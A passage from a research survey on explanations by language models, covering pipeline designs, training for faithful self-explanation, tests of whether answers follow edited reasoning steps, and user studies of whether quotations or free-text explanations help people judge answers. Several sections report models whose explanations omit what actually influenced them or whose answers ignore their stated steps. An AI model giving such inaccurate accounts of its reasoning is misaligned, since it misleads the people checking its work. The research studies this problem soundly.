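The first two rows show that human explanations are often not enough without the question. Removing the question lowered the score by 5.6 points with three choices and 12.2 with five. In the hamburger example, the second model would be given "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" and have to choose among "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". "Tasty" fits both a hamburger and a good time. The question rules it out by asking what people are trying to do, but the second model isn't given the question, and the worker wrote the explanation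 for someone who had just read it.

On e-SNLI, the loss was only about one point. The workers had instructions to write explanations that made sense on their own, and these usually reveal the label.

The last two rows concern the first half of the pipeline. A model that explains before choosing an answer has no chosen answer to support. For the hamburger question, it might write "a hamburger is a popular food", which is true but suggests "tasty". To write a better explanation, it has to choose "have fun" first, at least implicitly. The pipeline's first model would then have made the decision, as in the ferry example.

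A joint model doesn't have this difficulty, because T5 writes its answer first and can fit the explanation to it. Its explanations led the second model to the right answer 8.5 points more often on the three-choice questions. This advantage doesn't make the explanations more faithful. Some of it is probably label leakage, because an explanation fitted to an answer can name that answer.

The T5 pipeline also answered less accurately than the joint model, although it had twice as many parameters. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that pipelines are suited to tasks where the evidence is in the text, but not to common-sense reasoning. They then turned to tests of joint models, such as the one with added noise.

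### Designs between a pipeline and a joint model

CAGE and PINTO avoid the first problem by also giving the answering model the question, but that model can then answer without using the explanation. Wang and colleagues use training to discourage this in PINTO. The large model that writes PINTO's explanations, one for each answer choice, stays unchanged during training, so it can't learn a code for signalling answers.

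The smaller answering model trains on the normal explanations and on damaged ones. In some damaged examples, the program hides the explanation, and in others it replaces part of it with random words. The model then has to be less confident. Instead of a probability of 1 for the right answer, its target is

target = (1 − ε) × (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others) + ε / (number of choices)

With three choices and ε = 0.3, the target is 0.8 for "have fun" and 0.1 for each of the others. Wang and colleagues call this counterfactual regularization. They report that PINTO answered more accurately than the answering model did without it, including on datasets it had not trained on. They also report that its explanations were more faithful than those of competing systems.

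However, their measure of faithfulness was leakage-adjusted simulatability, which does not test whether the model used the explanation. The training also requires less than it seems to. "Have fun" is still the most probable answer when the explanation is missing, so the model can keep working out the answer from the question and just report lower confidence. Random words are easy to recognise, so a model could also meet the target by checking whether the explanation is readable, without using its content. Replacing the explanation with a readable one from a different question would be a harder test.

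Another way to make an answer depend on free text is to limit what the second model can do. *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation* (Latcinnik and Berant, 2020) uses a language model to write a hypothesis and a simple classifier to choose the answer most similar to it. For the hamburger question, a hypothesis about enjoying oneself would lead to "have fun". The two models are trained together, so they could in principle develop a private code, but a classifier that only measures similarity has little ability to interpret one. Extra terms in the loss favour natural text without repetition. The system performed about as well as models that answer directly. However, this design may encourage label leakage, because the easiest way to make a hypothesis similar to an answer is to name the answer.

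*Summarize-then-Answer* (Inoue, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to HotpotQA. One model reads the question and the three most relevant paragraphs and writes a short summary. A second model answers from the question and the summary, without access to the paragraphs. Unlike the second model in the CoS-E pipeline, it doesn't have to guess the question. For the "Apple" question, a good summary might be "Andrew Wood of Mother Love Bone died days before the planned release of 'Apple'. He had been the singer of Malfunkshun."

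Summaries can also be clearer than supporting sentences. A supporting sentence that begins "His film roles include" is unclear on its own, but a summary can name the actor and leave out irrelevant details.

The researchers had only 2,379 human-written summaries of this kind for training, covering about 3 percent of the HotpotQA training questions. They started with a model trained to summarise news, trained it further on these examples and then used reinforcement learning on the remaining questions. The reward combined several scores, including how short the summary was, how grammatical it was and whether the second model answered correctly from it. They took the geometric mean of these scores, so a summary that scored zero on any of them received no reward.

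The summaries compressed the text 2.9 times as much as extracted sentences did. People judged them sufficient for answering the question slightly more often, by 2.5 points, and the system answered about as accurately. The researchers kept the second model fixed during this stage of training, so the two models could not learn a shared code. But the reward also required the summary to contain the right answer, which could train the first model to choose an answer early and write the summary around it. A reader would still have to check the summary against the paragraphs.

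### Training models to explain themselves more faithfully

Pipelines change how a system produces its answer. Researchers have also left the answer as it is and trained the model to describe its reasons better. The correct explanations depend on the particular model, so nobody can write them in advance, and the training examples have to come from the model's own behaviour.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, hid each word of a text in turn and recorded how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. The word with the largest effect became the explanation. For "I hate waking up early", which the model classified as negative, that word might be "hate". They wrote each explanation in three styles: naming the word, repeating the sentence with the word hidden, and replacing the word to change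 the answer, as in "I love waking up early." They trained two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 50,000 such examples.

An explanation passed the test if the model changed its answer after the corresponding edit. On short social media posts, the 13-billion-parameter model's pass rate rose from 14.0 to 25.5 percent for naming words, from 11.0 to 20.4 percent for hiding them and from 30.3 to 59.5 percent for replacing them. Across both models, three tasks and three styles, 15 of the 18 pass rates improved. Training on the right answers to the same tasks mostly didn't help.

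The rates are still low, partly because hiding one word often doesn't change an answer. Even the explanations constructed for training passed only 30 to 44 percent of the time for the two models. The benefit carried over reliably to new tasks only in the style that names words. A model trained on the social media posts improved by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news topics. Training in one style also improved the others, which suggests that the models learned more than a fixed format. However, all three tasks were simple classification, and the explanations mostly concerned a single word.

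Free-text explanations need a different reward, because they can mention an influence in many ways. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, insert a word or a hint into a question and record whether the answer changes. They reward the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation when it changed the answer, and for leaving it out when it didn't. In one example, the question says Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding "secretly" changes the model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", the explanation should mention the secrecy.

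The measure of success was the correlation between whether an insertion changes the model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentions it. A model that mentions every insertion, or none, scores 0, and one that mentions exactly the insertions that change its answer scores 1. If 50 of 100 insertions change the answer, a model that mentions 40 of those and 10 of the others scores 0.6.

The untrained models scored near zero. After training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.536 on inserted words and Qwen3-8B scored 0.404. On hints such as a teacher's supposed opinion, the reported scores are 0.664 and 0.607. These last two need checking, because the paper gives the same figures for another experiment, in which the models learned only to say whether an insertion had changed their answer. Models trained that way could often detect an influence but still left it out of their explanations.

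The improvement carried over to new datasets, including yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, but barely to the other kind of insertion. Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training on inserted words. Training on hints did not help with inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A model that learns to mention a teacher's opinion has therefore not necessarily learned to report whatever influenced its answer.

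Part of the gain may also be an artefact. Before training, Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions changed the answer, and they did not update these labels as the model changed. The trained model's decisions may have drifted towards the old labels, which would raise the score without better reporting. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they treated an insertion as unimportant. This helps avoid false mentions but gives readers less information.

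### What happens when someone edits the steps

If a model's answer depends on its written steps, a person should be able to correct the answer by correcting a step. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tasks where the steps determine the answer by a fixed rule. In one, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking checklist items true or false and adding up the points for the true ones. If the model gives 8 points and someone changes a 2-point item from true to false, the grade should become 6.

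They first checked whether a model's answer followed from its own steps. They then edited the steps, had the model answer again and checked whether the new answer followed from the edited steps. The table gives the percentage of cases for the two largest of the 12 models tested.

| Task | Llama-3.1-70B, own steps | Llama-3.1-70B, own and edited steps | Qwen3-235B, own steps | Qwen3-235B, own and edited steps |
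|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 70 | 64 | 83 | 70 |
| Checking claims through sub-questions | 81 | 59 | 45 | 10 |
| Checking statements against a table | 47 | 35 | 66 | 56 |
| Predicting what a program outputs | 60 | 43 | 74 | 16 |

Qwen's result on computer programs shows that a model's answer can agree with its steps without depending on them. Its answer followed from its own steps in 74 percent of cases, but it followed from the steps both before and after they were edited in only 16 percent. The model could evidently work out the output from the program without the steps. Most of the larger models followed the edits much better on the grading task, where the points have to come from the checklist.

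Ignoring an edit is sometimes correct. If someone inserts a false step that contradicts the program, a model that relies on the program gives the right output. But models were generally more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected a mistake, which is the opposite of what a person checking the models' work would want.

Telling the models that the steps might have changed and should take priority had mixed effects. On grading, it raised the share of cases in which Qwen3-8B followed the edited steps from 52 to 63 percent, but on checking claims, the strongest version of the instruction lowered that share from 31 to 21 percent. Training the model on pairs of responses, with a reward for the one that followed the edited steps, helped more on grading, where the share rose to 73 percent. On checking claims, the same training improved the model's accuracy from 63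 to 92 percent and its agreement with its own steps from 72 to 93 percent, but the share that also followed the edits stayed at about 30 percent.

The most effective change was to have a program apply the rule instead of the model. When Somov and colleagues let eight of the models pass their steps to such a program, the gap between the two percentages fell below 3 points in most cases. Part of the original gap had therefore come from models misapplying the rule. On the programming task, the change also stopped them from skipping the steps and calculating the output directly.

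This is also a pipeline, but with a program in place of the second model. It works because a fixed rule connects the steps to the answer. A checklist with points has such a rule, but there is no fixed rule for getting from "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" to "have fun".

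## Which kind of explanation helps people judge an answer?

Most people who read an explanation want to know whether the answer is right, not how the model works. Supporting sentences help because a reader can check them against a source that existed before the model answered. A free-text explanation can supply a step that the source leaves out, but the reader then has to decide whether to believe that step.

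*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) uses an invented example to show the value of checking a model's decision against the text. An online comment praises a new restaurant's barbecue, with a mild swear word for emphasis. A language model wrongly decides to remove the comment. Its free-text explanation is that the word is a personal attack, and a chain of thought adds that the platform forbids personal attacks. Both sound reasonable to a moderator who hasn't seen the comment. If the model quotes the comment instead, the moderator can see that the word describes the barbecue, not a person.

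A moderator could easily read all of such a short comment. Quotations save more work when the evidence is in a long document, but readers still have to do any further reasoning themselves.

### Accepting or rejecting an answer

*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people notice wrong answers. A system used Wikipedia to answer real Google questions, and crowd workers accepted or rejected each answer. The researchers chose the questions so that half of the answers were right. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. Some heard the answers, as they would from a voice assistant, and others read them on a screen.

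The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. Each figure comes from 75 workers, who judged 40 answers each.

| What workers received with the answer | Spoken | On screen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2 | not tested |
| The system's confidence | 68.1 | not tested |
| Confidence and one sentence from Wikipedia | 75.6 | 74.7 |
| Confidence and a whole passage from Wikipedia | 70.4 | 77.6 |
| Confidence and a one-sentence summary | 71.3 | not tested |

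Quoted text helped people more than the confidence figure alone, except when they had to listen to a whole passage. Nearly 65 percent of listeners found the passages too long, while over 85 percent of readers thought the length was right. The researchers had removed questions where the answer was right but the passage didn't justify it, so quotations may help less in ordinary use.

The summary is the closest this experiment comes to a free-text explanation. The researchers wrote it by fitting the main facts of the passage into a sentence about as long as the quoted one. It did not help significantly more than confidence alone, perhaps because it contained too much information for a listener to take in. Someone reading on a screen can reread a dense sentence, so the result doesn't show that quotations are better than summaries there.

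A genuine quotation can still mislead people into accepting a wrong answer. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system answered Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a sentence that describes him as a Portuguese priest and friar. Many workers accepted the answer, although the sentence has nothing to do with adoption. Plausible evidence of this kind accounted for 60 to 65 percent of the workers' mistakes.

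Most of the other mistakes involved evidence that shared words with the question. When asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, the system answered 30. It quoted a sentence that gave 30 as the total for the National and American Leagues and 15 as the number in each, so a careful reader could have corrected the answer.

Workers accepted 40 percent of the wrong answers when they had only the system's confidence, and 30 percent when they had whole passages on a screen, the most effective type of quotation.

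### When a convincing explanation is wrong

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) directly compared retrieved text with explanations generated by a language model. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool readers, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. For each claim, they gave GPT-3.5 ten retrieved paragraphs, and it generated a short paragraph explaining whether the claim was true.

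People judged 59 percent of the claims correctly without help, 73 percent with the ten paragraphs and 74 percent with the model's explanation. The explanation also saved time. But accuracy differed greatly between cases where the model's verdict was right and cases where it was wrong. Each row of the table represents 16 people.

| What people saw with the claim | Correct when the model was right (%) | Correct when the model was wrong (%) | Minutes per claim |
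|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 49 | not given |
| Ten retrieved paragraphs | 79 | 54 | 2.5 |
| The model's explanation | 87 | 35 | 1.0 |
| The model's arguments for and against the claim | 73 | 56 | not given |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87 | 43 | 2.7 |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. Adding the paragraphs helped only a little, although people took the time to read them. Arguments for both sides made people less likely to accept the model's wrong answers, but also less likely to accept its right ones.

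The model's verdict was right for 78 percent of the claims, while the group that read the explanations was right for 74 percent. That group would have done slightly better by copying the model's verdict.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current ones make fewer mistakes. The table gives a rough idea of how this changes the comparison. If the model is right for a share *a* of the claims, explanations and paragraphs lead to equally good decisions when

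87a + 35(1 − a) = 79a + 54(1 − a)

This gives a = 19/27, or about 70 percent. If the model were right 95 percent of the time, people would judge about 84 percent of the claims correctly with explanations and 78 percent with paragraphs. But they would still accept about two thirds of the model's mistakes. The calculation assumes that people would respond to a better model's mistakes in the same way, but those mistakes may be harder to notice.

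Some people recognized that an explanation was wrong, most often because it contradicted itself. One true claim jokingly described how the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and ended up in a grave in New York. The model labeled the claim false, but generated an explanation that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave is in the Bronx. A reader could work out the right answer from this explanation alone.

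Readers can't tell from an explanation alone that it is wrong if it is consistent but false. For example, researchers asked a model both to support and to refute the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history for wins. The model wrote that he ranks third when asked to support the claim, and fifth when asked to refute it. Fifth is correct, but a reader needs a source to find that out.

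### Quotation, paraphrase and checking time

Besides showing supporting sentences or generating free text, a system can rewrite its sources to varying degrees. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) compares several degrees of rewriting. One question used in the comparison is whether the directors of the films *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division* come from the same country.

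- A quoted answer gives sentences from the sources about the two films and their directors, and the reader has to draw the conclusion.
- A paraphrased answer gives the same information in new words. The answer and its sources each imply the other.
- An entailed answer can leave out details and draw conclusions, as long as they follow from the sources. Here it is "No", followed by the information that one director is Argentine and the other British.
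- An abstractive answer can also add claims that the sources don't support.

GPT-4 first wrote a quoted answer to each question and then rewrote it in the other forms, so every version started from the same sources. Thirty-one trained crowd workers evaluated answers to 480 questions. They rated how useful and fluent the answers were and judged whether the citations supported each sentence. The researchers also recorded how long the workers took.

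Workers found answers more useful as the wording moved further from the sources, but took longer to check them. Paraphrasing alone increased checking time by more than 40 percent. In another system, GPT-4 answered without sources and a Google tool added citations afterwards. This system's sentences took about three times as long to check as quoted ones, and the citations fully supported only 43.4 percent of them. Citations from Google's Gemini, which the researchers tested in August and September 2024, fully supported only 15.0 percent of its sentences.

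Extra citations explain part of the delay. The system that added citations afterwards had 3.14 citations per cited sentence, compared with 1.19 for the quoted answers. But Gemini's sentences took longer to check than any of the rewritten versions of the quoted answers, even though Gemini gave only one citation per sentence.

How much rewriting helps depends on the question. For questions like the one about the directors, paraphrasing didn't make answers more useful, but drawing the conclusion did. The same was true of medical questions, where quoted answers were often long and only the freer forms of rewriting could shorten them. When the question asked for an explanation for a third-grader, simpler wording alone helped.

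The support rates describe systems from 2024 and are probably too low for current ones. The extra time needed to compare a reworded sentence with its source is less likely to have disappeared, because it depends more on the reader than on the system. However, the workers judged only whether the citations supported a sentence, not whether the whole answer was right. Their usefulness ratings don't show whether the answer was right either, since many of them could not have known.

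A system could also give a short conclusion and quote the sentences it follows from. For the question about the directors, "No" and two short quotations would be enough. Si and colleagues found little benefit from combining an explanation with its sources, but their readers received ten paragraphs averaging 188 words each. That result gives little evidence about an explanation with two well-chosen sentences.

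### Do HotpotQA scores reflect what readers gain?

Developers can't run a user study for every new system, so they rely on automatic scores such as HotpotQA's sentence F1 and joint F1. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of what these scores can miss. The question asks for the area of the desert around Ghanzi, a town in Botswana. A system gave the right answer, 900,000 square kilometres, and selected two sentences as support. One correctly placed Ghanzi in the Kalahari Desert, and the other described the town's size. The system left out the sentence that gives the desert's area.

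The system found one of the two marked sentences and added a wrong one, so its sentence F1 was 0.5. If it had found the marked sentence about the desert's area instead of the other one, its score would have been the same, but readers could have seen where the number in the answer came from.

To compare scores with readers' opinions, the researchers recruited 75 crowd workers and took the output of ten systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard. They added five artificial systems, including one that combined right answers with random sentences. Each worker saw one system's output for 25 questions and rated whether each explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct, and whether it helped them understand how the model had found the answer.

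The automatic scores mostly agreed only weakly with these ratings. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and most values were below 0.5. They also grouped measures that tended to rise and fall together. Scores for answers were in the same group as people's ratings of whether the answers were correct, but sentence F1 and joint F1 were not grouped with any human rating.

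One score that did belong with the ratings of explanations was LocA, which measures whether the selected sentences contain the answer:

LocA = I / (A + O)

A is the number of times the answer occurs in the text, I is the number inside the selected sentences, and O is the number outside them. If the desert's area occurs only once in the text, the Ghanzi selection scores 0 and a selection that includes the area scores 1.

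The groups are uncertain because the study covers only 15 systems. For example, joint precision and joint recall were in the same group as the human ratings, but joint F1, which combines the two, was not.

Joint F1 also agreed less with people's ratings for newer systems, and in some later periods the relationship was negative. Schuff and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. That is plausible, since the leaderboard ranks systems by joint F1. But the trend comes from only ten systems divided into overlapping 12-month periods, so a few unusual systems could have produced it.

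The ratings are only opinions, and people who feel helped don't necessarily make better decisions. In the study by González and colleagues, half of the workers who received only an answer said the system's responses had helped them decide.

### Ratings of free text and its usefulness

People's ratings of a free-text explanation can depend on which other explanation they see beside it. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, when people compared CoS-E with ECQA, they found useful background knowledge in 30.0 percent of CoS-E explanations and 85.8 percent of ECQA explanations. When they compared each collection with explanations by a T5 model instead, the shares were 45.8 percent for CoS-E and 62.6 percent for ECQA.

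Another test also showed the difference in quality between the two collections. The researchers wrote sentences that merely combined the question with its answer, and asked people whether they would give such a sentence, the collection's explanation or neither to someone without the necessary background knowledge. People chose the ECQA explanation over the sentence for 73 percent of 100 questions. For CoS-E, they rejected both options 92 percent of the time. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* therefore provides good evidence that people recognise an empty explanation when they know the right answer, but it doesn't show whether they would have found the answer themselves.

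*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having people answer each question before and after reading a model's explanation. Five people answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer. They called an explanation useful if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, not useful if the answer was wrong after reading, and unclear in its effect if the answer was right both times. The table gives the results for yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, in percent.

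| Model | Model's correct answers | Useful | Not useful | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60.0 | 20.3 | 25.8 | 53.9 |
| T5-3B | 56.7 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 46.7 |
| T5-Large | 67.0 | 15.1 | 44.1 | 40.8 |

T5-Large answered most accurately but wrote the least useful explanations. Across all three models, the correctness of an answer had almost no relationship to the usefulness of its explanation. Similarity to explanations written by people predicted usefulness equally poorly.

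The "not useful" group includes both people whom an explanation misled and people who would have been wrong anyway, so the table doesn't show how often explanations did harm. An explanation also could not count as useful when people already knew the answer.

An explanation can help readers reach the right answer even when its facts are wrong. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a cultural movement in New York. The model's explanation dated the start of the movement to the late 1600s and Capone's birth to 1888. The movement actually began in the early 20th century, and Capone was born in 1899. The wrong dates still imply, correctly, that works from the movement existed during Capone's lifetime, and readers changed their answer from "no" to the correct "yes". They probably also came away with a wrong date for the Harlem Renaissance.

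Joshi and colleagues also found that useful explanations helped people answer related questions. Based on this finding, they created an automatic score that measures whether an explanation helps another language model answer such questions. The score tracked usefulness better than the model's accuracy did, but still weakly. Training T5-Large to improve the score raised the share of useful explanations from 15.1 to 17.0 percent and lowered the share that were not useful from 44.1 to 40.2 percent.

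Good ratings don't guarantee that an explanation is useful to another model either. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, trained one GPT-2 model only to write explanations and another to write explanations and choose answers. Three of the researchers rated the models' explanations for ECQA questions and found valid reasoning in 28.5 percent of the first model's and 10.7 percent of the second's. But a BERT classifier trained on each model's explanations did about equally well with either, answering 46.0 percent of questions correctly with the first model's and 46.8 percent with the second's.

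This experiment measures which explanations help BERT, and those may not be the ones that help people. The lower-rated explanations contained more new information, much of it false, and BERT may have picked up useful associations from text that would only confuse a reader.

### Checking an answer and predicting the model

An explanation can help someone check an answer even if the model never used it. In a study in *QED* (2020), raters judged 50 right and 50 wrong answers from a question answering system, some of them with explanations. The researchers prepared these explanations by hand to imitate a hypothetical model that reasons in clear steps, so they could not show how the real system had found its answers. They still helped raters notice mistakes, though only marginally, according to González and colleagues.

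Elbakian and Carton distinguish between using an explanation to learn how a model reached its answer and using the explanation's quality as a clue to whether the answer is right. They tested the second use by having GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro quote evidence from documents before answering, then comparing the quotes with evidence that people had marked.

Wrong answers often came with poor quotes, but not on every task. When GPT-4 checked scientific claims, its quotes had an average F1 of 0.76 for right answers and 0.11 for wrong ones. On MultiRC, the averages were closer, at 0.71 and 0.59, and for Gemini there was no difference.

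Part of the large difference on scientific claims may arise simply because one possible answer is that the document contains no relevant evidence, and a model that wrongly gives this answer has nothing to quote. The experiment also had no human readers, so it doesn't show whether a person who hadn't seen the marked evidence would recognise a poor quote.

Predicting the model's next answer is a different task from checking this one. The five supporting sentences for the "Apple" question let a reader confirm that Malfunkshun is right, even if the model just took the first band name that wasn't in the question. But the sentences would also lead the reader to expect right answers to similar questions, where taking the first new band name could easily fail.

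In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, explanations that didn't come from the model itself still helped with prediction, probably because models often share reasons. Other models are unlikely to share a rule about band names, so a reader can't foresee the model's mistakes from an explanation that leaves out that rule.
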